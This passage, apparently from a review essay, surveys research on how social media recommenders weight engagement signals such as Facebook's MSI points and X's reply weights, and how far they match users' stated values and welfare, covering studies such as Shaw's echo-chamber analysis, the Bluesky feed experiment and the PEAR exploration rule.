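Facebook objected to the coverage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accepted that the issues were serious and that outsiders should hold the company to account, but accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to staff. Spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. A spokeswoman told Metz that the new metric was no "sea change", because Facebook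 had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests on a subset of users before the launch. These replies dispute claims about the company's motives and how much influence it had, but don't address the finding that reducing the downstream component reduced false content.

### Repairing the metric

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the downstream change beyond civic and health posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, its metric for meaningful social interactions, to improve people's experience, but it would now reject improvements that materially lowered the metric.

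Facebook changed the points several times. During 2020 it reduced reshares and angry reactions to 1.5 points each. It later planned to cut the angry reaction to zero from about October, when it would also stop counting deleted and single-character comments. According to a planning document quoted by Metz, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 points for the angry reaction would be "more externally defendable".

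Comments kept a high weight. In Ana's case, if a comment is still worth 30 points, removing the points for anger lowers the reshared attack's score only from 1.75 to 1.55, which is still almost twice the photo's score. Narayanan suspects that the 2020 changes backfired, because they made comments far more important than anything else and divisive posts reliably attract comments. He acknowledges that nobody can confirm this interpretation of the weights without more documents.

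In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

### Shaw's study of the news people shared

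Friends often share political views, so favouring friends can also favour the like-minded. Shaw's 2025 study, *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, tests whether the 2018 change did this and how it affected the news that Americans shared. Facebook's parent company supplied the data, which show how often each of five groups of users, from very left-wing to very right-wing, saw and shared each article. To study the effects on news, Shaw used about 811,000 articles that 35 popular outlets published between January 2017 and January 2019.

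Shaw first measured homophily, here the extent to which posts reach people with similar politics to the sharer. Because the data don't record whose post a user saw, Shaw measured how well one group's shares of an article predicted how often another group viewed it the following month, after allowing for how often the second group had already viewed it. Homophily is high if this link weakens quickly as the political distance between the groups grows.

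Shaw compares the nine months before the change with the nine months after and concludes that homophily roughly doubled. The estimates are in logarithms, and converting them exactly gives a larger increase, to between 2.4 and 3.5 times the earlier level.

Shaw then estimated how three features of news sharing responded to each 1 per cent increase in homophily:

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Reliability gap: how far engagement with less reliable outlets exceeds engagement with reliable ones | +0.41% |
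| Average divisiveness of shared articles | +0.05% |
| Tribalism: how much more readily people share news that fits their politics, once they have seen it | +0.46% |

These figures imply that tribalism rose by about 70 per cent and divisiveness by about 6 per cent over the whole increase in homophily. The divisiveness result is the least certain, because a language model scored a sample of headlines and a second model, trained on those scores, estimated the rest.

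The reliability scores come mostly from a survey of Americans. Outlets that scored below about the level of USA Today gained roughly a fifth in shares per article, and those above it lost roughly a fifth. But the three lowest-scoring outlets lost engagement, which Shaw attributes to a separate, simultaneous update that favoured trusted sources.

Shaw explains the results with a model in which people share news partly to win approval. Suppose Ana sees a dubious article that flatters her party. If her post will mostly reach people who agree with her, she is less likely to face criticism and more likely to see others pass it on, so she shares it, even if her own beliefs have not changed. The news in people's feeds became slightly less like-minded after the update, because they saw fewer posts from the publishers they followed. They therefore did not share more partisan news simply because they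 saw more of it.

There is fairly strong evidence that something about Facebook changed the mix of shared news. The gap on Facebook between less and more reliable outlets was stable before January 2018 and widened afterwards, but visits to the outlets' websites and Google searches for them showed no such divergence.

It is less clear that homophily was responsible. Shaw uses the update as an instrument, much as researchers used LinkedIn's random assignment, and this works only if the update affected sharing through homophily alone. But the update also gave 30 points to comments and substantial reshares, which could have favoured divisive news even if posts had still travelled between the same people. The estimates in the table also rest on only 18 monthly observations. In concluding that welfare fell, Shaw counts only how well informed people are and leaves out whatever they gain from others'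 approval.

### Choosing weights in general

Milli and colleagues ask how a designer should set points like Facebook's. They describe each behaviour by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more often people engage in the behaviour with items they value, on reflection, than with items they don't. Noise is the error in the recommender's prediction of the behaviour, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to induce the behaviour artificially, for example with a misleading headline.

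In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and user utility is the chance that the better item ranks first. The best weight for each behaviour is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose a video service can use clicks and thumbs-up ratings. On average, the better of two videos scores 1 point higher for predicted clicks, with an error variance of 1, and 2 points higher for predicted thumbs-up, but with an error variance of 4.

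| Weighting | Clicks | Thumbs-up | Chance that the better video ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful behaviour only | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| In proportion to faithfulness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 80% |
| Faithfulness divided by variance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 84% |

Clicks should get more weight here, even though a thumbs-up reveals more about what the user values. A designer who knew only which behaviour was more meaningful would wrongly give more weight to the thumbs-up.

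The two producers in the model can also spend effort on gaming each behaviour. Gaming is equally hard for both, and both gain equally from moving up, so they put in the same effort and it cancels out. The order of the items stays the same, and the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy a behaviour is to game. The producers still lose, because each must spend effort just to keep up. They would prefer more weight on behaviours that are hard to game. They waste little effort when noise makes the ranking almost random, and also when there is so little noise that gaming can't change the order.

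The result for users assumes that gaming leaves an item's value unchanged. Milli and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if producers' effort improved their content, and it would also fail if the effort made the content worse. Peretti and the Polish party described the second case, in which producers changed the material itself and not just the headlines. Strategy-robustness therefore matters to users as well when a designer is in Facebook's position. It is hard to measure before producers have adapted, and Milli and colleagues suggest relying partly on what producers report.

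They tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, using pages with at least 100,000 views in a given month of 2017. The test covered six responses: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry. A "love" counted as one unit of value, and every other response counted as its correlation with "love". The weights used to rank each month's pages came from the previous month's data.

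Weights based on both faithfulness and noise produced more total value than weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights, which were 1 for a like and 5 for every other reaction. The weights based on both were highest for "love" and "wow". The top-ranked pages also contained less misinformation, as judged by fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality sites.

The gain in value comes partly from how value was defined, since nobody asked users whether a "love" meant that they valued a page. The results for misinformation and site quality are more informative because neither was part of the definition. The test left out comments and reshares, which caused most of the trouble at Facebook. It also ranked pages that publishers had already written, so it can't show what they would have written once "love" reactions became the best way to reach readers.

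## What X and Bluesky feeds show against what users say they value

Facebook's surveys and tests became public only through leaked documents. Outside researchers can also compare a feed with what its users say they want, and X, formerly Twitter, makes this fairly easy because it offers two feeds. The Following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows. An algorithm picks and orders the posts in the For You feed, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, the company continuously trains this ranking on likes, reposts and replies "to give you a positive experience".

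### Scoring a feed against its user's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford-led study of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The researchers recruited participants using quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. Participants stated their values in a survey and installed a browser extension that collected both of their feeds. The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and hedonism.

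A language model trained on human judgements then scored how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers estimated whether expressing a given value made a post more or less likely to reach For You. They used only posts from accounts that participants followed, so the results don't cover posts from strangers. Posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe got the largest boosts, while posts about caring for others and being dependable got the largest reductions.

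To compare these boosts with what each person valued, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula for n values is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five values.

| Value | Ana's ranking | Rank by frequency in accounts she follows | Rank by the algorithm's boost |
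|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Protecting nature | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Independent thought | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Keeping society safe | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tradition | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences between Ana's ranking and the accounts she follows add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. For the algorithm's boosts, the squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is −0.1.

The real averages were 0.30 for followed accounts and −0.15 for the boosts. So people mostly follow accounts that share their values, and the algorithm then favours posts that run slightly against those values. The second figure describes only the boosts, so Ana's finished For You feed could still broadly match her values if most posts from the accounts she follows already do.

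The tilt differed by party. The table gives the average correlation with users' own values.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm boosts | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users think it boosts | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values that attract their likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values that attract their reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values that attract their replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second, preregistered study, the figure for the boosts was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans.

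### Replies as a signal

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, yet X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, a 0.5 per cent chance that Ana will reply to a post adds as much to its score as a 13.5 per cent chance that she will like it. If she replies, the algorithm finds more posts of the same kind, and she may reply to those too.

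The evidence about replies is weaker than three of the researchers suggest in an article carried by Stuff, where they call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". The study had 961 engagement events with value scores, from 149 participants. If 6.8 per cent of those events were replies, the finding about replies rests on about 65 events. The paper leaves testing the feedback loop to future experiments.

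There is also a simpler explanation, because the study seems to have estimated one set of boosts for all users rather than a set for each person. If the feed boosted tradition equally for everybody, that would count as misalignment for anyone who ranks tradition low, whatever that person had replied to. Two other comparisons of X's feeds fit this explanation. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts in For You than in Following. The boost for right-leaning posts was similar across types of user, which suggests a general tilt rather than personalisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that the algorithmic feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2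 per cent for everyone else.

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, makes the stronger claim that the algorithm drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour. The study did not test this. It compared For You with followed accounts at one point in time, whereas a test would need several feeds that fit users' behaviour to different degrees. The study's figures suggest that the result would depend on which behaviour the feed predicts. A feed that got better at predicting likes and reposts would probably move towards users' values, because people like and repost what they agree with. The drift would come from predicting replies and giving them a high weight.

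X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has confirmed part of this account. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. Bier says that X multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15 in July 2026 and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but published no data with this claim. The change resembles the multiplier for closeness in Facebook's formula, which did not stop friends from resharing divisive posts.

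### Asking about the posts themselves

A list of values is an indirect guide to what someone wants to read. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users more directly. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic feeds of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts those users followed. They then showed each user these tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

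Overall, users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier and made readers angrier.

This is compatible with the negative correlation that Epstein and colleagues found, because people want many posts for reasons that have little to do with their values. A football score or a joke may express none of the 19 values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to the values they wanted to see. The order of posts in those feeds was uncorrelated with the order in X's engagement-based feed. The paper treats this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect users' values, but it could also mean that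 values are a minor part of what makes a post worth reading.

### The Bluesky experiment

These studies examined X's own ranking. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed, and a team led by William Brady of Northwestern University used this to run an experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. The university's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how the team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks and surveyed them every week.

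The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", was meant to limit the influence of a few extreme users. According to the study's supplement, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), its algorithm lowered posts from anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours (roughly the most active 1 per cent), penalised toxic posts and favoured constructive ones. Before any of this, the system searched for posts similar to those the user had engaged with, so similarity still helped decide which posts were available to rank.

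The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and by up to nearly 80 per cent afterwards, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, gives the post-election increase for political posts alone as 57.3 per cent, so the higher figure is probably for outrage. People with the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much their own network disliked the other party. They did not post, like or share significantly more than the other groups.

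The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxic content than the engagement-based one. Some of the fall in toxicity was by design, because the supplement lists a direct penalty for toxic posts. Kellogg Insight, however, presents the fall as a by-product of giving extreme users less weight, without any content moderation.

After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed. Participants rated statements such as "I enjoy using BlueSky for my daily social media activities" from 1 to 7. The advantage did not appear before the election, and the supplement lists enjoyment among the exploratory outcomes, which deserve less confidence than the main ones. The diversified feed also differed from the engagement-based feed in several ways, including taking half its posts from accounts the user followed and half from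 elsewhere, so the gain can't be credited to any single change.

Brady told Kellogg Insight that the new algorithm didn't make people quit out of boredom. The experiment was a poor test of that, because it required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, even if they found the feed dull.

### Changing people's feeds on X

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two feeds as part of the randomised experiment that found the one-way shift in political opinions mentioned earlier. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching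 had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

Switching the algorithm on or off did not detectably change users' well-being either. Switching it on lowered well-being by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and switching it off had an even smaller effect. If seven weeks of the For You feed harmed users, the harm did not show up in their life satisfaction. This is a coarse test, because a social media feed is a small part of most people's lives.

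The experiment also showed a weakness in using followed accounts as a record of what people value. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little, both on X and in earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. It also means that an algorithm may look better aligned with the accounts a person follows partly because it influenced which accounts they chose.

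Other researchers have changed X's ranking instead of removing it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi and colleagues, describes an experiment that used a browser extension to move polarising posts up or down. Ten days with fewer such posts made people feel about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. According to Milli and colleagues, showing fewer of these posts did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

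*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. The researchers used a browser extension to compare feed rankings among 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months from September 2024. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, while the others got one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another added news from credible outlets with varied politics.

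Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other fell by about 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. The researchers estimate that this would undo roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on social media than the control group did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which limited how much of anyone's feed it could change.

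The Bluesky result and this one therefore conflict on whether people prefer a calmer feed, which may be because the baselines differed. On Bluesky, the researchers compared the diversified feed with an engagement-based algorithm they had built themselves, while Stray and colleagues compared their alternatives with rankings that large companies had refined for years. The questions about users' experience also differed.

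### Are stated values the better guide?

A gap between a feed and its user's stated values indicates misalignment only if those values are a better guide to the user's welfare than the user's behaviour is. This is uncertain, partly because philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of and partly for reasons specific to these studies.

One argument for using stated values is that a reply doesn't show whether a user wants more posts like the one they replied to, whereas an answer to a direct question can. Ana may reply to a post because it interests her or because it appals her, and a ranking that counts both replies as interest will sometimes show her more of what appalled her. The evidence is strongest for political posts, where users said they wanted fewer posts like the ones the algorithm had picked. Bier's remarks suggest that X came to a similar view of angry replies.

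But valuing something differs from wanting to read posts that express it. Suppose Ana cares deeply about protecting nature and writes a careful reply to a post calling conservation a waste of money. The method that Epstein and colleagues used counts this as engagement with values she doesn't share, yet she may think the reply was the most worthwhile thing she did on X that day, and she couldn't have written it if her feed had shown her nothing to object to. People may also describe themselves in surveys as they would like to be, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences can predict behaviour poorly.

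Following stated preferences could also narrow what people see. Milli and colleagues reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. In Risco and Lleonart-Anguix's model, a feed like this would make Ana's reading more pleasant but leave her less well informed. A platform choosing from millions of tweets, rather than twenty, might find civil posts from the other side that she would welcome. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds ranked by values could turn into "value echo chambers", but guessed that many people want to see diverse content.

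How people rate a feed can also depend on the question they are asked. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. With the second kind, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The Bluesky questionnaire grouped enjoyment, fulfilment and the intention to keep using the site under a single heading, so a feed that raised one and lowered another could have appeared to make no difference.

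## Ranking for a utility that is not measured

A designer can reweight behaviours or update a proxy when results get worse, but both remedies need an independent sign of what benefits users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) proposes raising user utility without measuring it, by recommending unusual items to everyone and observing who keeps choosing them.

### A taste that engagement ranking never finds

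In the paper's model, a service shows each user two items per visit, and the user picks one of them or does something else. In the main example, a popular item is worth 1 to everybody and doing something else is worth 0. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a share p of users and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 0. If p is 0.1 per cent, a niche item is worth 999 to one user in a thousand. Suppose Fay, whose tastes few others share, is one such user.

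Values also vary randomly from visit to visit, and users always pick whatever is worth most to them at the time. The chance of picking a given item is

e^(value of the item) / (1 + sum of e^value for the two items shown)

The table gives the results for one visit. Utility is the expected value of whichever option the user picks.

| Items shown | Other users pick an item | Fay picks an item | Other users' utility | Fay's utility |
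|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 84% | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| One of each | 76% | 100% | 1.41 | 999 |
| Two niche | 42% | 100% | 0.55 | 999.7 |

Engagement barely reflects how much Fay gains, because a pick counts as one whether the item is worth 1 or 999. The service also can't identify Fay until it has shown niche items to many people who don't want them.

Searching for Fay reduces total picks even over many visits. Suppose each visit counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, so that a user's visits add up to the equivalent of 100. Finding Fay adds about 15.5 picks, or 0.016 per user among a thousand people. Showing everyone a mixed pair once loses about 0.089 picks per user. A service that maximises engagement will therefore always show everyone two popular items, and will never collect the data that would reveal Fay's taste.

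Besbes and colleagues prove that this policy maximises engagement whenever p is below a threshold, which is around 0.6 per cent with the figures above. If one user in a hundred shared Fay's taste, looking for those users would raise both engagement and utility, so the two goals conflict only when the minority is very small.

### The PEAR rule

Their alternative, PEAR, starts by showing each user a mixed pair. After every visit it updates the probability that the user is a niche fan. It keeps showing mixed pairs while this probability is at least p, its starting value, and otherwise switches to two popular items. Fay picks the niche item practically every time, so a user who picks anything else even once is almost certainly not a niche fan. Other users pick the niche item by chance 9 per cent of the time, so they see about 1.1 mixed pairs on average before the switch.

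Besbes and colleagues compare PEAR with showing only popular items when p is very small. The first column is the weight of each visit relative to the previous visit.

| Weight of the next visit | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that looks far ahead gives up almost no engagement, because the trial is short and its results last. Always including a popular item in the trial also helps, because two niche items would halve most users' chance of picking anything.

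The gain in utility deserves more caution, because all of it goes to people like Fay and everyone else ends up slightly worse off. The gain also stays at about 54 per cent however rare such people are, because in the model the niche item is worth more to each fan when there are fewer fans. If a niche item gave Fay a utility of 10 instead of 999, PEAR would raise average utility by less than 0.2 per cent.

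PEAR also needs p and the value of popular items as inputs in advance. Besbes and colleagues tested a simpler rule that needs neither. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then shows only the type the user picked more often. They drew the value of niche items from a continuous distribution. When few users valued niche items positively but some valued them very highly, the simpler rule again gave far more utility and slightly less engagement.

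There is some evidence that the benefits of variety can grow over time. *Evaluating for the long term* cites a YouTube experiment in which more diverse home-page recommendations increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect grew over more than four months.

PEAR relies most on the assumption that people always pick what is best for them. It can correct a recommender that has never tried the right item, but it can't help when people pick things they later regret. Someone who compulsively picked betting videos on every visit would look exactly like Fay.

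The model also assumes that the service observes choices perfectly. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies a recommender with noisy measurements of whether a user belongs to the majority or the minority. If the noise affects both groups symmetrically, recommendations become more concentrated and consumer welfare becomes more unequal. Other kinds of noise can raise or lower concentration.

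### Recommending only when it is likely to help

A more direct approach is to write down a utility function and filter recommendations by it. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) do this for leisure trips, defining utility as the enjoyment of an activity minus the burden of getting there. They object to collaborative filtering because "behavioral similarity is not welfare similarity". Ana and Ben may go to the same restaurants, but if Ana hates driving, a restaurant across town that is worth the trip for Ben may not be worth it for her.

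The first of two proposed filters allows a recommendation only if the probability that its utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold. The second allows it only if the expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available activity, is low enough. If nothing passes, the system makes no recommendation and people choose for themselves. The table shows results for 250 simulated travellers, comparing each person's trip with the one they would have chosen without a recommender.

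| Recommender | Average utility | Worse off | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Filter on probability of benefit | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Filter on regret | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

With no recommender, average utility was 0.052. The standard recommender therefore raised the average but left two in five people worse off. The filters closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge, though they withheld a recommendation about half the time.

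Even a recommender with perfect knowledge of preferences left more than a quarter of people worse off, partly because it ignored congestion and what they would have chosen themselves. So a large share of disappointed users doesn't prove that a recommender has the wrong objective. The filters' success also depends on a utility function that Uğurel and Yabe wrote themselves. A real service would have to estimate how much each person dislikes travelling, and that estimate would be another proxy.

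### Asking users

Some platforms now ask people about individual recommendations. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears in the video feed and asks how well the last video matched the user's interests. When Facebook's earlier rules for inferring interests identified a video as a match, the users surveyed agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time.

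Very few people see the survey, so Meta trained a small model to predict the answers from the main system's existing predictions, such as how likely the user is to like or share the video. The new model has a precision of 63.2 per cent and finds 66.1 per cent of true matches, up from 45.4. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Gai (2026) reports that satisfaction improved on another short-video service with a system that uses sparse questionnaire answers to adjust its recommendations in real time.

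These results are encouraging, but the better ratings partly reflect an increase in the quantity the system was trained to raise. More than a third of the videos that Meta's model labels as matches are still not matches. Meta reweights the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't, but it lists sampling bias as an unsolved problem.

Platforms also have to decide which question to ask users. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each. It tested how much the answers to each question improved a model's predictions of whether the user would come back the next day.

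| Question | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |

The team built the first of these questions into the ranking. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, reports of bad content fell by 1.36 per cent and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent.

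Of the three questions, the one about time seems closest to asking whether the video did the user any good, but it didn't help predict who would return. A platform that selects questions by how well they predict return turns the survey into another proxy for retention. People who open an app compulsively could truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short-term return and don't establish any longer-run value to users.

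Conversational assistants have the same problem. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta predicts which changes to an assistant will raise engagement before testing them on users. They trained a classifier to predict whether a person would start another session within six hours. Across 113 comparisons, the raw score predicted the wrong direction 31 times, and the calibrated score never did. But they warn that a poorly chosen label yields "a precise score for the wrong construct", which calibration cannot repair. A person might return within six hours because the assistant was useful, or because its first answer didn't work.

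### Controls and retention

Explicit controls let users correct a recommender without waiting for a survey. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts. They found a way to copy an account's history, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently. The accounts first watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some then skipped such videos, while others watched them and marked them "Not Interested".

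Both signals reduced unwanted content, and "Not Interested" usually worked better, even though the accounts had just watched the videos. However, users can reach the button only through the share menu or by long-pressing a video. When some accounts went back to watching the topic without objecting, many of their feeds filled up with it again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which fits someone trying to give up gambling, but someone who has started cooking again would consider it good service. The accounts behave the same way in both cases, so the recommender would need information about whether the person still wanted to avoid the subject. A lasting block on a topic would record that wish, and later viewing would not override it. The findings may also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025)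 found that earlier audits of the app were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

Everyone supplies data on retention, including people who never use a control, but retention is hard to trace to a single recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses Pinterest data to look for behaviour within a session that predicts future visits. Several shallow signals, including clicks, seemed to predict return but became negative predictors after the analysis controlled for how much people had seen. Saving items remained a positive predictor. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month Pinterest experiment with about 12 million users per group. A ranking that predicted which saved items people would revisit increased clicks on such items by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

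Measuring for longer usually doesn't change the decision on a new feature. In *Evaluating for the long term*, industry experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 Netflix tests, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 per cent of the time.

The exceptions tend to involve content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some quality safeguards, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

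Measuring retention can therefore identify content that attracts people at first and then drives them away, but not content that people regret and keep coming back to. The experts' stated target was long-term business outcomes, so their agreement is weak evidence of how often engagement and welfare diverge.

### The *Better Feeds* proposals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of researchers and former industry staff, proposes rules that would push platforms towards "long-term user value". The group thinks that lawmakers have posed a false choice between today's feeds and chronological ones, which reward people for posting constantly. Its main proposals for the United States are:

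- Platforms should publish the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge their own product teams.
- They should offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of which supports long-term value, and honour users' requests to see or block types of content. Minors should get such a recommender by default, or an unpersonalised one if the platform doesn't know what has long-term value for them.
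- They should continuously keep some users out of design changes for 12 months or more, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them.

Better surveys alone can't stop a company from putting its main metric first, as Facebook did. A platform could publish excellent measures of user value and still promote the teams that raise clicks. The rule on product teams addresses this problem.

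Twelve months is long enough to detect a reversal like YouTube's. It might have missed the one at Facebook, where the published results cover only the first month and the second year. The group also lists a long comment as a stronger sign of what a user wants than a like or a click, but Facebook's experience with comments makes that doubtful.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute mostly lets platforms define long-term value, but requires them to disclose how they measure it. This avoids writing a theory of welfare into law, but a company could comply by defining long-term value as retention.

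### The objection that there is no agreed utility

All these repairs assume that a recommender should maximise something. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the field has no coherent account of what that is. Researchers usually describe recommenders as estimating people's preferences and finding items that satisfy them. This amounts to a moral justification of recommenders, on the grounds that satisfying people's preferences makes people better off.

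Khosrowi and Beck think this justification is defective because researchers haven't worked out how choice, preference and welfare are related. The field relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. It is therefore unclear whether recommenders have any real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

PEAR infers from Fay's choices that she prefers niche items, and then infers from this preference that they benefit her. The first inference fails if she picks them out of habit, and the second fails if she wants something that is bad for her. Another problem arises if earlier recommendations created her preference, because the recommender would then be satisfying a want it had produced.

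Khosrowi and Beck call for a research programme to put recommenders on sounder foundations. Others have suggested different standards. In *Recommended Selves*, for example, Brown (2025) asks how recommenders affect people's ability to be their authentic selves. A feed could do well by that standard and still leave many preferences unsatisfied.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Designers can't avoid moral choices by letting users vote, because somebody still has to decide what users will vote on.

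An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender raised a more practical version of the objection in a comment on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay by Vendrov and Nixon. The essay asked why recommenders aren't already aligned with their users' values. The engineer replied, "I genuinely don't know what this means", and asked how anyone would measure it. The engineer added that people would certainly rather have Netflix's recommendations than random ones, so the system was already aligned in a basic sense.

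Another commenter wasn't sure about that. They had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because these led them to watch more than they wanted, and they suggested testing, at a minimum, whether users are better off because the recommender exists. A third suggested surveys, such as asking people whether Netflix improves their lives and comparing their answers with how much they rely on autoplay.

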